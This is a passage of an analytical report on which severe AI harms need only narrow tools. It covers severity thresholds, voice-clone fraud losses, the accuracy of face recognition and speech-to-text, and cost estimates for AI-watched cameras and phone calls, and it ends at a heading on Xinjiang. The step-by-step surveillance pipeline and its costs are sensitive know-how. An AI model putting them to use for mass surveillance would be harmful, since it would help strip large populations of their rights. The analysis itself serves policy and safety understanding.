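# Which severe AI harms need only narrow, existing capabilities

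## What makes an AI tool narrow, and how can one tell whether a harm needs more?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a single kind of task, such as matching a face in a photograph against a database, following a person from one camera to the next, or turning recorded speech into text. Others, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, write, translate, program and answer questions in almost any field, and developers increasingly use them for long projects with little supervision. In several of the harms that people fear from AI, including mass surveillance, a government or criminal group does the planning and uses software as a tool, so software for one task may be enough. Public argument about AI catastrophe mostly concerns the broader systems, especially future ones that might plan and act against human wishes. But safety tests and laws designed for the most capable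 models can miss harms that less capable ones make possible.

### Narrow tools, general models and agency

A narrow tool is an AI system that people build or use for one kind of task. "Narrow" describes the system's range of tasks, not how well it performs them. Turchin and Denkenberger note in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that a narrow system can outperform every human in its field, which makes it dangerous if people can come to harm in that field.

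A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, calls much the same thing a "foundation model". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The California law instead uses a fixed threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training.

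General agency is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps and domains, planning and adapting without a person directing each step. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a self-driving car has a goal (get from one place to another), subgoals that keep changing (the route) and a model of the road that includes the effects of its own moves. Its agency is limited to driving. A language model that answers one question about tax law has broad abilities but hardly any agency. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes something similar to general agency as "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, with no human directing it.

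A threat model describes step by step how a harm would happen, who would cause it and by what means. OpenAI keeps one for each area of danger it tracks, and uses it to set the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

People can confuse a general-purpose model used for one narrow task with a specialised program, because the results may look the same. For example, a police force that wants transcripts of telephone calls can use a model that only transcribes speech or a large general model that accepts audio. Both are equally bad for the person on the telephone, but the force could also use the general model to summarise the call, compare it with last month's and give an opinion on whether the speaker seems disloyal.

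So a general model's involvement in a harm does not establish that the harm needed one. It is more useful to ask whether a specialised program could have replaced the model. A specialised program could do the transcription, but it could judge loyalty only crudely without a fixed list of suspicious words to look for. That harm does depend on the model's general abilities, even though the police give it just one job. Conversely, an AI agent that plans a whole operation may use a face matcher along the way, but that doesn't make the operation a narrow-tool harm.

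### How bad is severe?

Whether narrow tools can do severe harm depends a good deal on what counts as severe, and the institutions that have set a threshold have set very different ones.

OpenAI sets the highest bar for severe harm of those compared below. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

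American states have set lower thresholds. California's law defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York first set its threshold at 100 people, but an amendment lowered it to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Another firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the definition in the Illinois bill of June 2026 "virtually identical" to the other two. OpenAI now uses both the higher and the lower thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy these laws and the European Union's rules, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, and notes that the company's older policy may define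 catastrophic risk differently. If "thousands" of deaths in the older policy means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the older threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses.

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts to estimate how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity between 2025 and 2030. The levels run from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic", and the group described each level for ten types of harm. These include deaths, financial losses, and harm to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

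| | Deaths and injuries | Money | Loss of rights | Surveillance of millions that kills nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No entry | Outside, unless the economic damage is enormous |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No entry | Outside |
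| MIT FutureTech, "Severe" level | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Inside |

A government could track three million residents by camera and telephone, and use the results to keep them from travelling, meeting or worshipping as they choose, without killing anyone. OpenAI's older definition would not count this as a severe harm, however long it lasted. The state definitions would not count it as catastrophic either, because it involves no deaths or property loss, and a condition that goes on for years is hard to describe as a single incident. MIT FutureTech's scale would rate it at least "Severe", and the top level, "Catastrophic", has an entry for a "total surveillance state". The technology is the same in each case, but anyone who adopts one of the first two definitions has ruled out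 this kind of surveillance before examining the technology.

OpenAI's newer framework does include some political harm. Surveillance is not among its four risk categories, but "harmful manipulation" is, and it covers election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes.

There are reasons to be wary of the wider scale. Investigators can roughly count deaths and dollars, but they have to judge what qualifies as "near-total rights suppression". The scale's ten columns also equate different kinds of harm, and some of the results look odd. A privacy breach that affects more than a million people is "Severe", which would put the theft of a large shop's customer records on the same level as mass casualties. Conversely, an accident that kills 60 people is catastrophic in California but only "Substantial" on MIT FutureTech's scale, whose third level covers 1 to 99 deaths.

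For sorting AI dangers by the tools they need, severe harm is best understood as mass death, very large economic loss, or the loss of basic rights by a large population. The government that watches three million residents meets this definition, while a data leak does not. Readers who think only deaths should count can still see which cases remain without the rights column.

### Earlier attempts to sort the dangers

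In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that AI could cause human extinction without being general. They called an AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. They named three abilities, any one of which might be enough to make a system prepotent: outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people could react, and manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. They illustrated the second with a biological virus, which can destroy a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any natural sense, because the virus only has to defeat the immune system, a problem in one domain.

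The virus shows that general intelligence isn't logically necessary for a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that narrow tools are sufficient, because outdoing all the world's scientists is an extremely broad ability, and manipulating whole nations is not obviously narrow either. Critch and Krueger also stated flatly that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk because they were too limited in capability and scope of application. Their argument was about possible future systems that fall short of human-level generality but could still be far more general than a face matcher.

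Turchin and Denkenberger looked more closely at less capable AI. They sorted their scenarios by the level of AI (narrow, "young" or "mature") and by the source of the decisive action (human error, human malice, human risk-taking, the AI's own agency, the interaction of many parties, or no agent at all). Their list for present-day narrow AI includes an accident in critical infrastructure, dangerous biotechnology and a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage, but it has nothing under the AI's own agency. At this level the goals come from people, or from nobody in particular, and Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that methods for controlling a superintelligent system would probably be useless against narrow ones.

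Their grid is limited in two ways. They counted only human extinction or the end of civilisation as catastrophe, and by that measure they judged many narrow scenarios too small, such as a computer virus that affects just one kind of target. More of these scenarios would qualify if the measure included mass death or mass loss of rights short of collapse. The meaning of "narrow" has also shifted. Their narrow threats include a computer virus that deceives people through chatbots and adapts itself to many kinds of hardware. Today a designer would use a general-purpose language model for that. A list of "narrow" harms goes out of date as the technology changes, so a classification needs to record which ability each step uses.

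In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then moving from Google to Anthropic, ranked harms by how good models would have to be to cause them. Mass phishing (fraud by deceptive message) came first because it needed models hardly better than those of March 2025. Mass surveillance needed slightly better models, and mass unemployment considerably better ones. Individuals building biological weapons with a model's help came next, and AI systems eliminating humanity came last. Carlini saw all these harms as points on one spectrum and argued that people who worry about different parts of it have more in common than they think.

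His discussion of surveillance is especially useful because it goes step by step. Older machine learning systems, he wrote, can already track a person through thousands of cameras over a day, and speech-to-text software is good enough to make telephone calls searchable. Surveillance was still limited because some of the work needed people, who are expensive and occasionally refuse or talk to the press.

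But a harm can need only a weak model and still need a general one, which Carlini's ranking by quality does not show. Phishing is at the bottom of the ranking, and its tool is a language model, which is general. Surveillance is one place higher and relies largely on software that does one thing. Models have also improved since March 2025, so the order of the ranking is of more lasting interest than the gaps between harms.

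*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, has a similar ambiguity. It argues that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do almost everything a human can, while biological weapons, large cyberattacks and radioactive "dirty bombs" need only narrow expertise. The essay seems right that sceptics who think AGI is far off, or a confused idea, still have reason to worry about systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. But it uses "narrow" both for tools limited to one subject and for anything short of AGI. A model trained only on biological data is narrow in the first sense. A chatbot that explains to an amateur how to assemble a dirty bomb is narrow only in the second, because it is a general-purpose model, as is GPT-4o, the OpenAI model whose flattery Transformer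 cites as a present harm. The second sense covers almost every AI system in existence, from a number-plate reader to the latest frontier model, so showing that a harm doesn't require AGI is a much weaker result than showing that narrow tools are enough for it.

### A test in four steps

Each of these classifications captures one relevant factor: the difference between danger and generality, whose agency is involved, the cost of human labour, or the gap between today's tools and AGI. One can combine them into a test that applies to any proposed harm.

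1. Write the harm as a chain of steps, from the first act to the injury.
2. For each step, name the least capability that performs it today.
3. Ask who supplies the goals and the planning.
4. Take the general-purpose model away and see how severe the remaining harm is.

The analysis starts with ordinary threat modelling, which lists the steps that lead to the harm. Its main use is to keep a phrase like "AI-powered repression" from replacing an explanation. Some of the steps usually turn out to need no AI, such as a person making an arrest or collecting money.

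The word "least" matters in the second step because people use whatever is convenient. In late 2026 that is often a large language model, even for jobs that a small specialised program would do equally well. Classifying harms by the tool in use would therefore make nearly all of them look as if they needed a general model. The answer can also change over time, because a step that only a general model can perform this year may have a cheap specialised substitute next year.

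The third step separates harms planned by a human from harms in which the system itself decides what to do next. Planning here means coordinating the whole series of actions that leads to the harm and adjusting it when one of them fails. A self-driving car's choice of route doesn't count.

The fourth step must compare the general model with narrow tools plus a workforce that the actor could plausibly recruit, pay and trust. If the test assumed unlimited staff, no harm would ever count as needing AI, because a government could, for example, put a listener on every telephone line. This is the least exact part of the procedure, since two careful people could reach different results if they disagreed about how many informers a dictatorship can afford.

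Three results are possible. Narrow tools may suffice, so the harm stays severe without the general model. They may suffice only for a lesser version of the harm, one that reaches fewer people, costs more to carry out or works more crudely. Or the harm may need general agency, so the chain of steps leading to it can't be completed without a system that can plan and adapt across domains by itself.

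Some cases don't fit these categories well. Carlini describes a lone attacker who lacks the knowledge to make and spread a virus and gets it from a model with knowledge of several fields. The attacker supplies the goal and does the laboratory work. Without the model, the plan might fail completely, which would seem to call for the third result, yet the model has shown no agency. The attacker needed its breadth of knowledge. It is better to describe such a case that way than to class it under "general agency", because the remedies differ. Refusing to answer questions might stop that attacker but would not stop a system that pursues its own plan.

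### The test on a small case: fraud with cloned voices

A woman gets a telephone call in her grandson's voice, which a computer has generated from a recording. The caller says he has had an accident, is in custody and needs money within the hour. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) calls such frauds "distress scams". They are a convenient first case because they involve few steps and there are figures on the losses.

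The fraudster supplies the goal and plans the scam from start to finish. The first step is to find a family and a sample of the grandson's voice, which a person can do by browsing social media. Imitating the voice takes a voice-cloning model, which is plainly a narrow tool because it turns text or one person's speech into speech that sounds like someone else. A person can write what the voice will say. During the call, the fraudster can speak through the cloned voice, or play a few seconds of it and then take over, posing as a lawyer. Collecting the money requires an account and an accomplice.

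General-purpose models play a part in this sort of fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) distinguishes between chat generators, which write the scripts, and voice cloning, which imitates the relatives. Without a chat generator, the fraudster would lose help with writing the script, but the call to the grandmother could still go ahead much as before.

The loss figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual report on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and the first with a separate section on AI. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the report covers about a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, of which 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses were linked to AI. AI-linked fraud was around 4% of reported losses and averaged roughly $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of the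 AI-linked total, according to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50.

Distress scams accounted for just over $5 million, well under 1% of the AI-linked total, according to the breakdown in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million. Fraudulent business email, in which criminals use both AI-written messages and cloned voices, came to more than $30 million, and romance fraud to more than $19 million.

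These numbers depend on victims noticing that AI was involved and saying so, and the FBI itself warned that they may be too low. The FBI linked only a small share of the $8.6 billion in total investment fraud to AI, from which iTnews infers that most victims cannot recognise the technology. That may be right, but the share would also be small if most investment fraud simply used no AI. The numbers may also include some overcounting. PPC Land describes the total as covering schemes "referencing AI", which might include a swindler who promises profits from an imaginary AI trading program without using any AI. The figures also don't separate voice cloning from chat generators, so one can't tell from them how much of the $893 million depended on each tool.

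Even with generous corrections, the harm from cloned-voice calls to families falls far short of severe. The $5 million in reported losses would have to be two hundred times larger to reach $1 billion, and that total would come from thousands of separate crimes, whereas the state laws require a single incident. California's list of dangerous conduct includes theft by false pretence, but only when a frontier model commits it with no meaningful human supervision. On MIT FutureTech's scale, those losses are "Substantial", the middle level, though all AI-linked fraud taken together would count as "Severe". All the cybercrime losses Americans reported in 2025, with or without AI, come to about a tenth of the $200 billion needed to reach OpenAI's threshold.

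Narrow tools are enough for the crime as it exists, and the harm is real but small on this scale. A severe version, with $200 billion in losses, would take five million successful frauds at $40,000 a victim. Suppose, for illustration, that each success takes one person a week of work, including the calls that fail. The criminals would then need about 100,000 people working for a year. A criminal industry of that size is imaginable, but recruiting that many people would be hard, and keeping the operation hidden would be even harder.

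A general-purpose model would change this. Carlini argues the point about targeted phishing, in which the attacker studies each victim first. That research takes a person hours or days, so criminals reserve it for rich targets. A language model might do it in minutes and then keep up the conversation as well. He notes that the cost of running such models had fallen about a hundredfold in three years. If a system like that were combined with a voice cloner, the number of fraudsters would no longer limit the number of calls.

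For severe voice-cloning fraud, the answer is therefore the middle one, that narrow tools give a lesser version. The expensive steps, research and conversation, need a general-purpose model. Criminals would still choose the aim and collect the proceeds, so even the large version doesn't require general agency. The voice cloner gets most of the attention, but it is needed at either scale, so it doesn't determine whether the fraud requires more than narrow tools.

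## How do recognition, tracking and transcription add up to mass surveillance?

A government that wants to know where three million residents go and what they say has to record them, recognise them, follow them from place to place, transcribe their conversations, and find the few minutes of material that interest it. This involves more tasks than fraud with a cloned voice, but engineers have built separate narrow tools for most of them. How much these tools can do together depends on how their errors accumulate and whether anyone can afford to analyse what they collect.

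### The chain from camera to alert

British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, began a trial of live facial recognition at London stations in February 2026. The trial uses a short version of the chain. Officers draw up a watchlist of people who are wanted by the police or courts, or are under court orders. Cameras film part of a station, and software compares each face with the watchlist. When the software finds a possible match, it alerts an officer, who compares the picture with the person and decides whether to speak to them. The system deletes everyone else's biometric data immediately, but the force keeps the ordinary footage for 31 days.

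Mass surveillance would keep everyone's sightings, join them up and add speech.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails | Least tool that does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Light, sound, phone signals | Video, audio, call records | Darkness, bad angles, gaps in coverage | Camera, microphone, telephone exchange |
| Detection | A video frame | The position of each face, person, car or number plate | Misses small, blurred or half-hidden things | Object detector |
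| Face matching | A face and a watchlist | The closest match and a score | Misses listed people, flags look-alikes | Face matcher |
| Tracking | Detections from several cameras | A route with times | Loses people between cameras, confuses similar clothes | Plate reader, face matcher or person tracker |
| Speech-to-text | Audio | A transcript | Noise, accents, names, people talking at once | Speech recogniser |
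| Speaker identification | A voice and stored samples | The closest match and a score | Short samples, poor lines, imitation | Voice matcher |
| Linking records | Sightings, accounts, purchases | One file per person | Merges two people, or splits one in two | Database software |
| Search | A question | Clips or passages | Misreads the question, invents details | Preset filters, or a general-purpose model for open questions |
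| Alert | A score or a search result | A message to an officer | Too many false alarms | A simple rule |

Only the search step calls for a general-purpose model, and only when someone asks a question that the designers did not plan for.

### Matching a face

A face matcher converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar that list is to the lists for people on the watchlist. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it triggers an alert. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones. Thresholds can't be compared directly across products because each product has its own scale. London's Metropolitan Police typically uses a threshold of 0.64 and never goes below 0.6, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, while another product, Corsight Apollo 4, has settings such as 55.

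The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the software's error rates. The test used video from 2022, in which 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, walked repeatedly past police cameras among ordinary crowds in London. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the passes by people on its watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one in 5,700 passes by people who weren't on the watchlist when the list held 18,000 pictures, and one in 57,000 when it held 1,800. False alerts grow roughly in proportion to the watchlist because each extra picture is another that a passer-by might resemble.

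The hit rate varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider range than the laboratory found between ethnic groups. Ordinary pedestrians may be harder to recognise, because the weather was bright and the organisers had asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

Face recognition is much easier with good photographs. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, found that the best algorithm missed the right person in 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% for the best algorithm of 2014. The photographs were fairly well-controlled portraits, so the results are a better guide to identifying someone from a passport picture than to picking a face out of a crowd.

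### What share of alerts is correct?

One error in 5,700 sounds tiny, but it applies to everyone who walks past, and hardly any of them are on the list. To find the share of alerts that are correct one needs three numbers: the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist (*p*), the hit rate (*h*) and the false positive rate (*f*). Then

share of alerts that are correct = (*p* × *h*) ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

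The numerator represents true alerts and the denominator represents all alerts. When *p* is very small, even a small *f* can make false alerts far outnumber true ones.

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each use of live facial recognition from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The watchlist usually held 17,000 to 19,000 pictures. The entries total about 4.6 million faces and 2,880 alerts. Of those alerts, 17 were false, so about 99.4% were correct. Officers never confirmed around 50 of the alerts that the force counts as true, but even if all of those were wrong, nearly 98% of alerts would still be correct.

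About one face in 1,600 triggered a true alert. If the hit rate was 89%, as in the laboratory's test of the other product, roughly one passer-by in 1,450 was on the list. The false positive rate was about one in 270,000.

| Crowd and system | False positive rate | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| The Met's crowds and results, 2026 | 1 in 270,000 | 99.4% |
| Same crowds, Corsight's tested rate at threshold 55 | 1 in 5,700 | 78% |
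| Same crowds, at the limit in British police guidance | 1 in 1,000 | 38% |
| A tenth as many listed people, Corsight's tested rate | 1 in 5,700 | 26% |

The police guidance that the laboratory cites suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000 in most situations. As the third row shows, if a system only just met that standard, most of its alerts on a London street would be wrong.

The rail trial, by contrast, produced almost no alerts. By June 2026 its cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology. By the end of the trial the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with a single false match and no arrests directly from the system, according to Liang's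 *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The trial's false positive rate was at least as good as the Met's. With the Met's crowds and watchlist, 330,000 faces would have produced about 200 true alerts. Either very few listed people passed the cameras or the software missed them, and the published totals don't show which. The Met's register has the same gap, since nobody can count the wanted people its cameras missed.

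Police forces often quote the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts this at 0.0003%, based on 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. That figure measures the risk to a passer-by. An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner, a local news site.

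The remaining errors may affect some groups more than others. Eight of those 10 false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, though the Met called the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. With Corsight's software, the National Physical Laboratory found no significant difference in false alerts between groups at a threshold of 55, but did find one at 50 and below, so an operator can introduce a disparity by lowering the threshold. Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a report on audits by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

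A correct alert means only that the person was on the list. Big Brother Watch (2025) pointed out that the police did not want to arrest most of the people whom the Met's system flagged. Some people are on the watchlist so that officers can check whether they are obeying a court order. The formula does not depend on why someone is listed, so it would work the same way for a list of trade unionists.

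Larger systems would need lower error rates. If a city of nine million people had enough cameras for each resident to pass ten a day, a watchlist of the current length would produce about 330 false alerts daily at the Met's false positive rate, and nearly 16,000 at the rate in the Corsight test. A watchlist ten times as long would produce about ten times as many false alerts, unless the operator raised the threshold and accepted more misses.

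### Following people and hearing them

A single match places someone on one street at one moment. To get a route, software must recognise the same person at the next camera. This is easy for cars, because a number plate is a unique label and reading it is a narrow task. For people on foot, software can use the face when a camera sees it clearly. Otherwise it has to rely on clothes, build and likely walking time between cameras, and a mistake at one camera carries over to the next. If each match from one camera to the next were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of routes would be entirely correct after ten matches. A clear view of the face or plate along the way lets the system correct earlier mistakes.

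Repeated sightings also make misses less important. If misses were independent, a matcher that misses 11% of passes would miss the same person twice in a row only about 1% of the time. They aren't fully independent, because a person wearing a sunhat at the first camera is probably still wearing it at the second. But a system that watches someone for weeks can still be much less reliable at each camera than one that has to stop a suspect on the spot.

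Speech recognition has its own measure of accuracy, the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words people actually said. If someone says "meet me at the north gate at nine" and the transcript has "five" in place of "nine", the error rate is one in eight, or 12.5%, though the error is in the most useful word. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, a free speech recognition model, reported error rates under 3% on clearly read audiobooks but about 14% and 18% on two standard collections of telephone conversations. Systems have improved since, but a supplier's figure for clean recordings may still understate the errors on telephone calls.

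Even those older error rates are low enough for searching. If the software catches a given word 85% of the time and the speakers say it three times, it will catch the word at least once in more than 99% of calls, again assuming independent errors. The software misses unusual names more often, because it tends to replace them with common words.

A transcript doesn't show who was speaking. In a phone call, the number usually identifies the account holder, but recordings from a microphone in a public place need speaker identification, which works much like face matching. The software turns a voice into numbers, compares them with stored samples and applies a threshold, so the formula for correct alerts applies here too.

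### Joining the records

A sighting is more useful when it is linked to a name, an address and a list of friends. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, described how a federal agency could identify an anonymous social media user in the United States. The user once connects the account to a shop to get a discount. The agency legally buys a bulk dataset that includes the connection, and can then match the account to a real identity and perhaps a home address. This takes little intelligence, because a database can join two tables that share an email address. The main technical risk is that it joins the records of two different people.

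*AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, describes a fuller version, in which an imagined system notices a minor offence such as littering, adds it to the person's official record and alerts the authorities at once. Most of this could run on fixed rules if someone had trained a detector for littering.

Fixed rules don't help a watcher find something that nobody anticipated. Older video tools offered a few dozen preset searches, according to a *Financial Times* article quoted in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026). Newer ones accept ordinary language, so an intelligence officer can search for two men handing a bag to each other, or for a vehicle that has recently changed colour. A European official told the newspaper that the tools let the authorities look for behaviour as well as objects.

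Vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take both pictures and text, are responsible for the change. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, gave the example of finding a zebra. An older detector had to be trained on many pictures of zebras first, while a vision-language model might find one without having seen a picture of it, because it has read that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. Stanley also noted that older tools could already search for a man in a purple shirt with a violin case. A police force therefore does not need a general model for much of what it would want to find, such as the colour of a coat or the direction of travel.

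The newer models also make different mistakes. An older detector never reports something it has no category for, while a vision-language model may report things that aren't there, miscount people or ignore part of the request. Stanley cited a trade tester who found one such product's results a mix of very impressive and very bad. An officer may be less inclined to check a fluent description of a fight that never happened than a bare score.

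### Why collection outran analysis

For a long time, governments could record far more than they could understand. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much telephone and internet data the agency was gathering. Ball, who worked on the original reporting for the *Guardian*, recalls that the agency then struggled to show Congress what it had gained. It had spent billions of dollars, and its one clear success was catching an $8,500 donation to al-Shabab, a Somali militant group. The NSA's director had wanted to collect everything, but the agency could not analyse that much data in real time.

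The data could still be harmful despite that record, because a programme that is poor at finding terrorists, who are rare, can be good at reconstructing the life of a person the government has already picked out. The search for terrorists goes poorly because, under the false-alert formula, almost every lead will be wrong in a very large population with a tiny *p*. Once the government has a name, *p* no longer matters, because nobody needs to search the population for that person.

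*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier, 2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying, which the debate after Snowden tended to merge. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought. A detective who spies on someone plants a microphone and reports what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap decades ago, because phones, browsers and payment cards generate its records automatically, but spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen. Schneier made the same distinction in a journal article, *AI and Spying* (2026), and in Malwarebytes' *In conversation* he classed the NSA's collection of data about calls as surveillance.

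His distinction roughly matches the difference between narrow and general tools. Speech-to-text is narrow, but it deals with conversations, so it already crosses into spying, even though it can't judge what a conversation means. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) quotes the writer Zoe Hitzig, who draws the line differently. For her, surveillance tracks what people do, while spying works out what they intend. By that definition, transcribing a conversation is not yet spying. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on a future in which AI could transcribe, interpret and "triangulate" data on each citizen. Transcription and much of the cross-checking between records are narrow work. Interpretation is the part for which governments used to need large numbers of people.

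### What would it cost to watch every camera?

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of removing that limit. Like Carlini, he thought a shortage of staff had held mass surveillance back. He supposed that a government ran a cheap general-purpose model on all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States, processing one frame from each camera every ten seconds. Each frame would take up 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, at 10 cents per million tokens.

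A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera produces 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens. Processing them costs $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion for all the cameras, which Patel rounded to $30 billion.

If a human guard could watch 20 screens at a time, 100 million cameras would need five million guards on duty at every moment. Covering nights and weekends with four shifts would take 20 million guards, who would cost $800 billion a year at $40,000 each. Patel's figure is about a twenty-fifth of that.

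Published prices suggest that Patel's figure is roughly right but rather uncertain. Stanley reported a calculation by the programmer Simon Willison that a Google model could analyse 68,000 photographs for $1.68. At that price per frame, Patel's scheme would cost just under $8 billion. Stanley also put the cost of analysing continuous video at roughly 10 cents an hour, which would bring the total to $88 billion. Both prices predate Patel's figure, and prices have been falling.

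Patel's estimate leaves out several costs. It covers the model's input but not the descriptions the model writes, and suppliers normally charge more for output. A 50-token description, at four times the input price per token, would add a fifth to the bill. The cameras also have to send their pictures. If a compressed frame takes 100 kilobytes, each camera needs only about 80 kilobits a second of bandwidth, but the whole country would produce over 30 million terabytes of pictures a year. Storing them all for a year, at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, would cost about $7.6 billion. A government could avoid most of this cost by keeping the written descriptions and discarding the pictures, but it could then never check a description against its picture.

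Getting access to the footage is harder than storing it. Many of the 100 million cameras belong to shops, offices and households, and some record only to a device on the premises. A government would have to buy the feeds, compel the owners to share them or install its own cameras. Patel pointed out that Americans currently have no constitutional protection for data they have given to a bank, telephone company or email provider. Those records are therefore easier to get than his 100 million video feeds, and may provide more information for the money.

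One frame every ten seconds is also too few for some purposes, such as following a particular car. A pedestrian covers about 14 metres in that time and a car in town well over 100, so either could cross a camera's view between two frames. The scheme could still show that a crowd had gathered in a square or that a van had stood outside a building all afternoon.

Patel expected the price of a given level of AI ability to keep falling tenfold each year, which would reduce the 2026 bill to about $3 million by 2030. Carlini observed a hundredfold fall over three years, and at that slower rate the 2030 bill would be nearly $70 million. A large state could pay either, so the difference matters less than the fact that network connections, camera maintenance and police officers are not getting cheaper as fast as the model. Within a few years, the AI could be one of the smaller items in the budget.

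Narrow tools could lower the cost immediately. Most commercial surveillance cameras already have some video analysis built in, according to Stanley. A simple detector could discard frames of empty corridors and car parks and pass on the rest. If one frame in 20 remained, Patel's estimate of $31.5 billion would fall to $1.6 billion. That estimate assumes a general model answering open questions about every scene, but a government that mainly wanted to know who went where could just log faces and number plates as they passed. This should cost less to compute, though it would need more frames from each camera.

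### What would it cost to listen to every call?

The same arithmetic applies to phone calls. If each of 340 million Americans spends 20 minutes a day on calls, and every conversation has at least two people in it, that is at most 3.4 billion minutes of conversation a day, or about 21 billion hours a year. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and this total and the figures that follow are proportional to it.

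Transcribing all these calls would cost about $2 billion a year at the 10 cents an hour that Stanley gave for video, and audio alone should cost less. Listening to all 57 million hours a day would take seven million people working eight-hour shifts.

A general-purpose model could read the transcripts for around 1% of the cost of transcription. At 150 words a minute, a year of calls comes to roughly 250 trillion tokens, which would cost about $25 million to read at Patel's price. A government that had already paid for transcription would therefore have no financial reason to leave out the general-purpose model. The main obstacles would be the law, the need for telephone companies to cooperate, and encrypted apps, which carry many conversations that those companies can't access.

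Software that can read every call can still produce mostly false leads. If the average call lasts five minutes, there are 680 million calls a day. Suppose 1,000 of them concern a plot the government wants to uncover, and its software catches 90% of those but also flags one in 10,000 innocent calls. It would raise about 69,000 alerts a day, of which 1.3% would be correct. A keyword search would probably flag far more innocent calls, because people also say "bomb" when talking about films and football. Without a language model, the government would mainly lose the ability to take the rest of the conversation into account.

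Checking 69,000 alerts for ten minutes each would take about 1,400 people an eight-hour day. A large security agency could hire that many. It would need far fewer if it were willing to punish people for calls nobody had checked.

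## How far can repression go with these tools alone?

A government that doesn't mind locking up the wrong people along with the right ones can manage with much less accurate tools than a police force that has to defend its arrests in court. London's error rates are therefore a poor guide to what face matching and database software can do for a dictatorship. What governments have done with such tools is a better guide, but most of the evidence consists of reports that a system existed and that arrests followed, which doesn't establish that the system made a difference. For China, a group of economists has tried to measure the effect.

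### Xinjiang

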